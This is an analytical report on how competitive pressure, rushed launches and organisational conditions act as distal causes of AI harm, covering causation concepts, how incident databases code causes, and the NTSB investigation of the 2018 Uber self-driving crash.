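# Competitive pressure and organisational conditions as distal causes of AI harm

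## Distal causes, contributing factors and background conditions

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, investigators usually find a technical fault, a missing safeguard or a human mistake close to the event. Further back, there may be a decision to release the system early, fear of a rival company or an understaffed safety team. Accident researchers have long argued that such conditions help to produce disasters in other industries. It is harder to establish whether they do so in AI, partly because AI incident reports rarely mention them and partly because people use the word "cause" in several senses.

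An invented case helps to keep those things apart. A company plans to release a chatbot on 20 June. In April a rival announces a similar product for 1 June, and the company's managers move their own launch to 25 May. One of the remaining checks, a three-week test of how the chatbot behaves in very long conversations, no longer fits the calendar, so they drop it. The test would have exposed a fault: after several hours of talk, the filter that blocks advice on drug doses stops working. Nobody notices. In July a user who has been chatting all evening asks about a painkiller, receives a figure twice the safe dose, takes it and ends up in hospital. The chain runs:

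rival's announcement → earlier launch → dropped test → unnoticed fault → wrong dose → injury

Each arrow is a claim that could be false. The managers might have moved the date anyway, to suit a trade fair. They could have kept both the new date and the test by borrowing staff from another team. The test matters only if it would have caught this fault, and the wrong dose matters only if the user did not check the packet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about much larger disasters. Every step in a pathway needs its own argument, and evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole.

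The *proximate cause* is the event or fault closest to the harm, here the filter that stopped working. A *distal cause*, such as the rival's announcement, leads to the harm only through several intermediate steps. A *contributing factor* makes the harm more likely or worse but is not what people would name as the main cause. Understaffing would be one if the company had employed only two safety testers, so that nobody could run even a shortened test in the weeks left. A *background condition* is something the harm depended on but that people explaining it take for granted, such as people asking chatbots about medicines.

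"Proximate" and "distal" describe distance along the causal chain, while "contributing factor" and "background condition" describe how someone explaining the harm treats a condition. Two people can treat the same condition differently. The rival's announcement is distal whoever explains the harm, but one investigator may list it as a contributing factor, while another regards competition as an ordinary fact of business and leaves it out. People have long disputed whether such judgements can be objectively right. *Causation Outside the Law* examines the view of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who thought the line between causes and "mere conditions" was often a matter of fact.

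Lawyers use "proximate cause" in another sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in Anglo-American law first decide whether the defendant's act in fact caused the harm, and then whether the connection is close enough for liability. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate or legal cause, and they disagree about whether it is a question of fact or of policy. A judge could therefore call a manager's decision a proximate cause even if an engineer would call it a distal one.

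Looking beyond the immediate cause of a harm can reveal other ways to prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observe that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the final step, and so propose remedies aimed at it, such as making engineers more careful or punishing users. They use the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In the invented case, repairing the filter removes one fault but does not stop a hurried manager from dropping the next test.

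### Four pressures that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI risk often group several pressures under one term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, including "competitive dynamics", which it defines as covering an AI "race", rapid development and deployment, and the pursuit of strategic or economic advantage. The experts who rated this risk gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest in the study. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) at 16.6% within five years if developers and governments carried on as before. Because the definition combines these pressures, a reader cannot tell how much of the experts' concern was about rivalry, how much about haste and how much about profit.

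In *rushed deployment*, a company releases a system before finishing the checks that the system needed. This is the cause closest to the harm. Pressure from a rival is one possible reason for it, and a chief executive's promise to investors is another.

*Competitive pressure* is the incentive to act faster or more cheaply because a rival might otherwise win users, investors, staff or prestige. *Race dynamics* are the narrower pattern in which each developer cuts precautions because it expects the others to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective-action problem in which one company spends less on safety, the others match it, and all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same positions in the race. Competition can also encourage safety. When hospitals are the customers, for example, the company with the more thorough testing may win the contract.

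*Understaffed safety teams* are one of the *organisational conditions*, the features of the developing or deploying body itself, such as its staffing, deadlines, budgets, lines of authority and safety culture. *Commercial incentives* are the rewards for revenue and the penalties for cost, which even a company with no rivals has. Writers easily confuse the two. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, suggests that managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, and also points to OpenAI's disbanding of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. The disbanding was a staffing decision. Revenue, rivalry or an internal quarrel over strategy could each have led to it, and only further evidence can show which did.

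Competition lies outside the firm and staffing inside it, and either can exist without the other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the AI race and organisational failure as separate sources of danger for this reason, and cites disasters that happened when rivalry was weak. By January 1986, when the Challenger space shuttle broke up, the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely faded, but the habit of keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety. Chernobyl was a state-run plant where an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a test. These cases show that haste alone does not prove an organisation was racing a rival. They are weaker evidence that no outside pressure existed, since a space agency without a serious rival still has to defend its budget and deliver the flights it has promised.

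If the invented company had no rival but still had only two testers, the test might still lapse when one of them fell ill. With ten testers who had the authority to delay a launch, the fault might never reach a user, even if the rival remained. In real cases, competitive and internal pressures often occur together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example, a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, involved engineers who worried about both their careers inside the company and its standing in the market.

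### Reason's Swiss cheese model

Most later accounts of how organisations contribute to accidents borrow from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Human error* (2000), Reason compares a hazardous system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others consist of people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move about. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all.

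Holes appear for two reasons. *Active failures* are unsafe acts, such as slips, mistakes and broken rules, by people in direct contact with the system. Their effect is immediate and usually short-lived. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses created by earlier decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They may lie dormant for years until an active failure and some local trigger expose them. Reason writes that they can produce time pressure and understaffing, which provoke errors, and unworkable procedures and design flaws, which leave lasting gaps in the defences. The decisions behind them need not have been mistaken, since a company may have had good reasons to hire two testers when it had one small product.

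In the chatbot case, the long-conversation test and the dose filter were two layers of defence. Dropping the test removed one layer, and the filter's fault left a gap in the other. A warning telling users to check every dose with a pharmacist would have been a third layer, and might have been enough to prevent the harm.

Reason had set out much of the theory ten years earlier in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), which argues that accidents in complex systems need several causes at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone. The paper traces failures from decision makers through line managers to working conditions, unsafe acts and defences. It also explains that managers tend to favour production over safety when the two conflict, at least in the short term, because spending on production brings fairly predictable returns and quick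 signs of success, while spending on safety mostly brings an absence of accidents, which is hard to see and partly a matter of luck. This explanation does not involve competitors. Competition can sharpen the conflict, but any organisation that has to produce something already faces it.

The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations found 387 root causes in 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984. Reason calculated that operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance work or managers' decisions. The figures support the idea that the last person to touch a system is seldom the only cause of an accident, though they also depend on how analysts looked for causes and classified them. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions in an accident model affect how an analysis is done and therefore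 its results. The Domino model of the 1930s pictures an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person as the cause. Investigators who use it will tend to find a careless worker, whereas Reason's model will tend to lead them to a manager.

Reason recognised that the theory of latent failures would be worth little if people could identify those failures only by looking back from a particular accident, because almost any organisation has some weakness that can look like a cause in hindsight. The theory needed indicators that analysts could measure beforehand and then connect to accident rates across many systems. Anyone who explains an AI incident by pointing to a small safety team needs the same kind of evidence.

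Even specialists disagree about what the Swiss cheese diagram means. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, questioned 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of whom worked in health-care quality. On average they answered 15.3 of 23 items correctly, where guessing would have given 11.5, and only three in ten recognised that an active error is one of the holes. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession. Part of the confusion comes from the diagram's history. Reason's earlier versions showed the chain of causes leading up to an accident, but the popular 2000 version leaves it out. That version shows slices and holes but has no place for the decisions behind them, or for the competitive pressure behind those decisions. Even the 1990 version has no separate layer for competitors and includes their influence only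 through the choices of decision makers. On that reading, competitive pressure is one of the things that lead managers to create latent conditions, rather than a latent condition itself.

### Whether it happens, and whether it happened here

"Does competitive pressure cause AI harm?" can be a question about general or singular causation. *General causation* concerns whether a condition raises the risk of harm across many cases, while *singular causation* concerns whether it helped to bring about one particular harm. For example, smoking causes cancer in general, but it may not have caused a particular patient's cancer. The training text *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis Help* gives a workplace example: workers under time pressure do not always take shortcuts, although it is easy to assert that time pressure made them take the shortcuts they did.

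Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that companies facing a close rival drop an important test in 40% of launches, and other companies in 20%. Suppose also that a serious fault reaches users in 30% of launches without the test and 10% of launches with it, and that rivalry makes no other difference. Then the share of launches with a serious fault is

- with a close rival: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%
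- without one: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%

Rivalry doubles the rate of dropped tests, but it raises the rate of serious faults only from 14% to 18%. The effect of a distal cause tends to shrink when the steps between it and the harm also have other causes, so a real distal cause can be hard to detect in a small collection of cases. If rivalry never makes a launch safer, it accounts for about four of every eighteen serious faults among companies with rivals, but we cannot tell from the percentages which four.

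Investigators usually assess causation in a single case with the *but-for test*, under which a condition is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both tort and criminal law. It works well for conditions close to the harm. For example, engineers can run the test that was skipped on the same version of the chatbot and see whether the fault appears. For conditions further back, the investigator has to judge what managers would have done that spring if no rival had made an announcement, which nobody can check by experiment.

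The test also gives awkward answers when more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose the rival's announcement and a quarterly revenue target were each enough, alone, to make the managers bring the launch forward. They would still have moved the launch without either one, so neither passes the test, although it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused their decision. Courts face the same problem when two wrongdoers each do enough to cause an injury, and they hold both liable despite the test. The test can also let in too much. The internet passes because the user would not have been harmed without it, but that does not make it worth citing as a cause.

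### Which evidence answers which question

Incident databases collect reports of harms, and their editors *code* each report by assigning it to fixed categories. Counts of these coded reports are not enough to support claims about general causation, because the databases do not include hurried launches that went well, and without those nobody can compare the risk of a hurried launch with that of an unhurried one. The counts also fall short when the reports omit deadlines and staffing.

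Establishing singular causation requires detail about one case. Official investigators may be able to demand documents and question witnesses, and so trace the causes back into the organisation. A company's *post-mortem*, its own report on what went wrong and what it will change, can explain the technical fault very well, but the company chooses how far back to trace the causes. Leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal what the report left out, such as a message in which a manager names a competitor as the reason for a date. Such a message is good evidence that competition influenced the date, which is the first link in the chain, but it is little evidence for the later links, and whoever made it public had a case to argue.

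Surveys, interviews and staffing figures show whether a pressure exists and how common it is, but not what effects it has. Expert ratings are even less direct evidence. Saeri and colleagues state that their probabilities summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

To learn whether pressure raises risk in general, researchers need to compare behaviour under different levels of pressure. They can use natural experiments, in which an outside event increases competition for some firms but not for similar ones, though AI has had fewer of these than other industries. They can also create the pressure in a laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and examined whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position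 in the race. The main finding was that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. A company with lawyers, regulators and a reputation may behave differently from the people in the experiment.

Finally, formal models describe a race mathematically. The modeller specifies each developer's options and rewards, then works out what each would choose. This can show which assumptions lead to a race to cut precautions and which do not. Other kinds of evidence are needed to establish whether real developers meet those assumptions and what happened to the user in July.

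## What incident databases record about causes

People who want to know how often AI systems do harm, and why, usually turn to three public databases, which all depend mostly on the news. In the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, editors group news stories and other third-party reports into incidents, events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, put its size at more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports.

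The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also records disputes where nobody has yet shown harm. It had 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). To count as an incident, an event must be one "that becomes public", according to the definition quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). The third database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which groups news reports about the same event. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the three collections, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

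Editors have to decide what counts as one incident, and their decision affects any count of causes. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Editors can record the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case separately. Crashes of the same model of self-driving car often have separate entries. A single bad management decision could therefore appear in a database once or dozens of times.

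### The fields for causes

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts with basic facts about the event. Annotators can then add codes from several taxonomies, but many entries have none. Among more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 with codes for technical causes and 214 with codes from a taxonomy of harms. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) likewise found that most reports contained only the basic facts.

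*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), the taxonomy most directly about causes. GMF is designed for news reports that leave out most of the engineering. An annotator first records what the system was for, such as translation, which nearly every report makes clear. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving translation systems, along with expert knowledge, to infer what technology this system probably used and, from that, why it probably failed. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential". In a trial on 41 incidents, experts gave an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and 51% of all their labels were "potential".

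Inferring an incident's causes from earlier, similar incidents is reasonable for technology, because translation systems tend to share weaknesses. It would not work for deadlines, since one company's schedule is little evidence of another's. The labels also depend on one another, so an early mistake about translation systems could spread to later incidents.

Annotators have recorded only technical causes. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common "known" failure is generalisation failure, in which a system fails in situations unlike those it learned from (68 incidents). Unsafe exposure or access follows with 47, and lack of transparency with 42. Elsewhere, the database describes the taxonomy as an account of "technological and process factors", but the taxonomy's fields cover only goals, technologies and technical failures. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that safe design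 also needs organisational processes, and planned to bring in experts on governance and human factors later.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced a taxonomy that separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from harms that may happen. Pittaras and McGregor note that an early version also had a limited set of causes, such as "robustness failure", along with details such as the system's owner and the sector using it. Neither they nor Paeth and colleagues describe a field for staffing, deadlines or competition.

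The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, supplies two more taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy records whether the main cause was a human or an AI system, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with "other" as an option for each. A language model has assigned these codes to incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarises the incident and then classifies it, so the codes cannot capture a cause that the news reports omit.

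The causal taxonomy can lose decisions like the one to drop the test in the previous section's invented chatbot example. The obvious codes for the overdose are "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment". The managers were human and acted before deployment, but the taxonomy allows only one set of answers per incident, and news reports would describe the wrong dose. A coder who did choose "human" would put the managers in the same category as a fraudster who clones someone's voice.

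Of the 988 coded incidents in the July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, 699 have the code "AI", 281 "human" and 8 "other". Only 22, or 2%, have the code "pre-deployment". The timing code describes when the risk appeared, and harm to the public nearly always appears after release, so the other 98% may still have had important causes before release.

In 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which builds on its older scheme for classifying AI systems. That scheme has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. "Economic context" comes closest to competition, but it describes the setting in which people use a system. For example, a hospital chatbot's economic context is health care, whether or not its developer was competing with other companies.

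| Scheme | What it records about causes | Place for organisational or competitive factors |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical failures, with the system's goal and technology | None |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Mainly harms; an early version had a few broad causes | None in the descriptions above |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment | Only within the broad code "human" |
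| MIT domain taxonomy | The kind of risk | "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure", as kinds of risk |
| OECD classification | The system and its setting | No separate dimension |

### Competitive dynamics as a kind of risk

Among these schemes, only the MIT domain taxonomy explicitly mentions competition. It sorts risks into seven domains and, in the version on the AI Incident Database, 23 subdomains (24 in a later version). Subdomain 6.4, "competitive dynamics", is defined much as it is in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The definition includes both a cause, competition, and its effect, a greater risk that developers or states "release unsafe and error-prone systems". Domain 7, which covers safety failures and limitations, separately covers such systems.

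*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident happened (GMF and the MIT causal taxonomy) from those that classify what harm it caused (the CSET and MIT domain taxonomies). Competition is a category in the second group. A coder who can choose only one subdomain has to decide between competitive pressure and the fault it produced, and the fault is nearly always easier to see.

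In their published instructions, Allmendinger and colleagues tell coders to assign each incident one subdomain, "the primary risk the incident realised". Coders choose competitive dynamics when the harm that occurred was "a race between developers leading to unsafe release". Incidents in which wrong information misled someone go under "false or misleading information". If a chatbot misled someone by giving the wrong dose of a drug, the incident would go there, even if a newspaper had published emails in which the company's managers discussed their rival.

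Under this rule, incidents in which competition mattered are spread across the other subdomains, where nobody can count them. If haste caused by a rival had contributed to 100 of the 261 incidents in domain 7, the published totals would be the same as if it had contributed to none. If a coder did choose 6.4 for one of those incidents, the count of technical faults would omit one that occurred.

The published totals do set an upper limit on how often coders chose 6.4. The AI Incident Database gives these figures for the five most common domains:

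- malicious actors and misuse: 283
- AI system safety, failures and limitations: 261
- discrimination and toxicity: 219
- misinformation: 109
- privacy and security: 76

The incident counts for all domains except two, human–computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harms, add up to 948. If each of the 988 incidents has one domain, at most 40 fall in those two. Competitive dynamics is one of eight subdomains that share those 40, so it accounts for at most about 4% of incidents and probably much less.

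The subtraction works only if each incident has a single domain, which the page does not state. If some incidents have two, a looser limit still holds. The page appears to list only the five most common values of each field, in descending order. The fifth domain has 76 incidents, so neither of the two missing domains can have more than 76, and competitive dynamics can have at most 76 of the 988 incidents, or about 8%.

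These figures do not cover every incident that the language model has classified. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated page that includes incidents from 2025, lists 426 incidents in the misuse domain, or 35% of the total, which implies about 1,200 incidents. It classes 2% as pre-deployment. Neither page supports a precise count for competitive dynamics, and even a precise count would show only how often coders thought competitive dynamics were the main thing to record. A figure below 4% is therefore compatible with the high severity rating from Saeri and colleagues' experts.

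### Hadan and colleagues' 202 incidents

In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan and colleagues (2025) looked for organisational causes and attributed 117 of 202 incidents (58%) to them. Their abstract refers to "poor organizational decisions".

Researchers started with 622 reports from the AIAAIC repository, dated 2023 and 2024, and took the 210 that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. After removing duplicates, adding new reports until November 2024 and screening out those without a verified harm, risk or public concern, they had 202. AIAAIC records the developer, the deployer, the system's purpose, the "media trigger" and the harm, but has no field for the underlying cause, so the researchers had to infer causes from the text. Two of them read the reports independently, created codes as they went and settled disagreements at weekly meetings. They could assign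 several causes to one incident.

They grouped the causes as follows:

| Group | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% |
| Human (mostly people abusing AI tools) | 69 | 34% |
| Technical | 25 | 12% |
| Developer (systems built with harmful functions) | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |
| No cause given | 15 | 7% |

The organisational group has seven codes. Lack of informed consent or transparency is by far the largest, with 81 incidents. Legal non-compliance has 32, poor business ethics 22, and platforms' lack of AI policy 12. Lack of data protection and vague policy information have six each, and lack of fail-safe measures has four. These counts add up to 163, more than the group's 117 incidents, because many incidents have more than one code. Since 81 of the 117 involve consent or transparency, at most 36 incidents, or 18% of the sample, are in the group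 for other reasons alone.

Some reports mentioned deadlines, staffing or competition, but no code covers these factors, so readers cannot search for them by code. One report described a breach of a hiring chatbot whose security had suffered because of a rushed launch, and it became an example of "lack of data protection". In another, a whistleblower alleged that Tesla had put business growth ahead of safety and kept selling self-driving technology it knew to be risky. That report became an example of "poor business ethics".

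The strength of the evidence for a poor decision varies by code. In the consent cases, outsiders could often observe the conduct without access to internal records. For example, LinkedIn used members' data to train AI without first asking them. Some cases of legal non-compliance rest on an official finding, such as the Dutch regulator's fine against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

However, in many of these cases the recorded cause nearly restates the incident. Of the 28 incidents in which a company reused personal data to train AI, 25 have lack of consent or transparency as a cause. Using people's data without telling them is the wrong that people complained about, so calling it the cause does not explain why the company did it. Managers may have misread the law, not cared, or feared that a rival would train a better model.

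The code for platforms' lack of AI policy rests on weaker evidence. Its definition covers the absence of "effective" rules or monitoring, so almost any harmful video that spreads can serve as proof. The researchers cite a deepfake scam on TikTok, which they say exposed the company's failure to moderate. This infers the company's decision from the bad outcome. A platform with strict rules and a large moderation team will still miss some videos, and only a comparison with the videos it caught would show whether its policy was poor. Another report under the same code concerned sexualised face-swap advertisements that, according to AIAAIC's own headline, violated platform policies, so a policy existed but failed.

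The sources behind the reports also limit what the researchers could observe. Developers first disclosed 6 of the 202 incidents, organisations using AI 4, large data holders 3 and whistleblowers 3, so at most 16 came from people with an inside view. Police, regulators and other legal authorities, some of whom can demand documents, disclosed another 46. Together these groups disclosed 62 incidents, so victims, journalists, researchers and other outsiders must have disclosed at least 55 of the 117 incidents with organisational causes. Later reporting may have added inside information to some of those. Hadan and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they "cannot fully untangle the internal decision-making processes" behind the incidents.

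The 58% also describes only reports the researchers chose for their privacy or ethics labels, not AI harms in general, and organisational conduct is most visible in privacy disputes. Even within its subject, the sample was far from complete: when the researchers checked 20 reports without those labels, 12 also met their definitions. Only 90 of the 202 incidents involved concrete harm. The study is good evidence that companies' conduct, and not just faulty software, is behind many public controversies about AI, but it does not estimate how often pressure shaped that conduct.

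### From event to record

A distal cause can appear in an incident database only if the company reveals it or fails to keep it secret, journalists learn of it, and the database's rules allow someone to record it.

Journalists usually begin with the harm. In the chatbot case, a reporter could interview the user, read the conversation and ring the hospital, but would find it much harder to learn about the April meeting at which managers dropped the test. Reports often omit even basic technical details. Paeth and colleagues cite self-driving car crashes where the reports contain nothing to distinguish one fault from another, and add that journalists sometimes merge separate events into one larger story. Allmendinger and colleagues found 3,828 incidents of malicious use, and for 1,706 of them the reports did not name the organisation that had provided or deployed the system.

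Timing also affects what databases record about causes. Where both dates were known, the date in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began. A lawsuit may reveal internal emails years later, and coding based on the first news stories will not reflect them unless someone updates the entry.

Companies seldom publish the explanations that incident databases lack. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that US-listed companies must make to investors, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them there. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so regulators may come to hold explanations that are missing from the public databases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn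 from their own incidents. A company that gives a technical explanation can at least announce that it has fixed the fault, but admitting that it skipped a test to beat a rival could help its opponents in court.

The rules on what annotators may infer then favour technical causes. Under GMF, an expert may record a technical failure that no report mentions if it is labelled "potential", but there is no such option for organisational causes. Allmendinger and colleagues are stricter and require a word-for-word passage from the reports to support every code, with "unknown" used where there is none. This prevents guesswork, but it also means that coders cannot record anything journalists left out. Their main coder, a language model, agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows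 that the two read the reports in the same way, but the reports could still be incomplete.

A low count of incidents coded as "competitive dynamics" is compatible with very different true rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a race with a rival contributed to 30 of every 100 incidents, that journalists discovered this in one case in ten, and that coders then chose "competitive dynamics" in one in three of those cases. The database would show one such incident in 100. It would show the same count if a race had contributed to only three in 100, journalists had discovered this in all three cases, and coders had again chosen the label in one of them.

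The filters can also exaggerate the role of competition. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that media coverage favours large companies in English-speaking countries, and five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents they matched to filings. The press also follows the rivalry between several of these companies most closely. A reporter who sees the industry as a race may blame a failure on competition with little evidence, while newspapers may never report an equally rushed release by a small supplier of hospital software.

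## Official investigations: the Uber crash, the Boeing 737 MAX and Robodebt

Official investigators can often obtain internal documents that journalists and database editors never see. The mandate their government gives them partly determines whether they use those documents to examine the pressure that led an organisation to drop a precaution.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was under the control of an experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An employee, the "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

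The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, published its findings 20 months later. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the end of the trip from the car's own data:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** the classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other".
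- **2.6 seconds:** it changes to "bicycle", and the system soon predicts that the bicycle will travel along the neighbouring lane.
- **1.5 seconds:** it changes back to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around the object.
- **1.2 seconds:** it becomes "bicycle" again, directly in the car's path. The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second.
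- **0.2 seconds:** the suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown.
- **0.02 seconds:** the operator turns the wheel. The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous locations, so it could not determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

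Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake moderately if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would only slow gently, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off in self-driving mode. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy. This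 is good evidence that the harm would not have occurred but for the disabled braking, a condition close to the harm. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing that December.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put a second employee in each car to note unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that the tablet made this practical and that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. The investigators concluded that the change had also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

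### What the board called a cause

The probable cause, in the NTSB's words, was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The board then listed three contributing factors at Uber's unit:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency", meaning people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works

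The NTSB attributed all of these to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation had "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

The NTSB uses "safety culture" to mean the values, attitudes and competencies behind an organisation's approach to safety. Uber's unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, although he or she had no experience in safety management. Supervisors rarely watched footage from the cameras facing the operators, but they caught 18 people breaking the phone rules when they did so between April 2017 and February 2018.

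Some of this evidence bears on the crash more directly than the rest. If the operator had used her phone on an earlier trip, a supervisor who checked her footage might have found out. The board also cites Uber's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy, but it found that impairment of the operator played no part in the crash. That failure helps to show that the organisation was lax, but not that its laxity contributed to Herzberg's death.

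The board discusses the missing second operator and the disabled Volvo brakes at length and includes both in its findings, but its statement of probable cause does not name either. Anyone who coded the crash from the statement alone would miss two of the decisions that investigators documented best.

### Deadlines and rivals in the press

The NTSB's report gives no launch date for Uber's driverless service. It mentions Waymo, the former Google project that was competing with Uber, only in a footnote about California permits. Journalists had already reported much more about both.

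Uber was struggling to meet a target of 20 km of driving per intervention, and pressure was growing to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by Autofile, a New Zealand motor-trade publication. The investigation, which drew on company documents and two people familiar with the Arizona operation, also reported that local managers wanted to give Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a ride without glitches when he visited in April. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported that he had earlier considered closing the loss-making unit, so the managers may have had reason to worry about his opinion.

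Other reports connect the pressure to particular choices. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarises a Business Insider investigation, which found that engineers were under pressure to make the ride smoother for a year-end demonstration, and that this meant having the car ignore some of what it detected. That is compatible with the explanation Uber gave the board, since false alarms also make the ride jerky. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* adds that switching to one operator per car doubled the miles two drivers could log, and that a safety driver emailed concerns to the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer.

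According to the caption of Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, Uber merged two groups around October 2017 to reach a driverless service "as quickly as possible", and mostly stopped carrying customers so that drivers could accumulate miles. Uber was removing the second operator at about the same time, which is consistent with pressure to launch quickly. The NTSB also records the end of passenger rides, but says only that Uber wanted to concentrate on development and testing.

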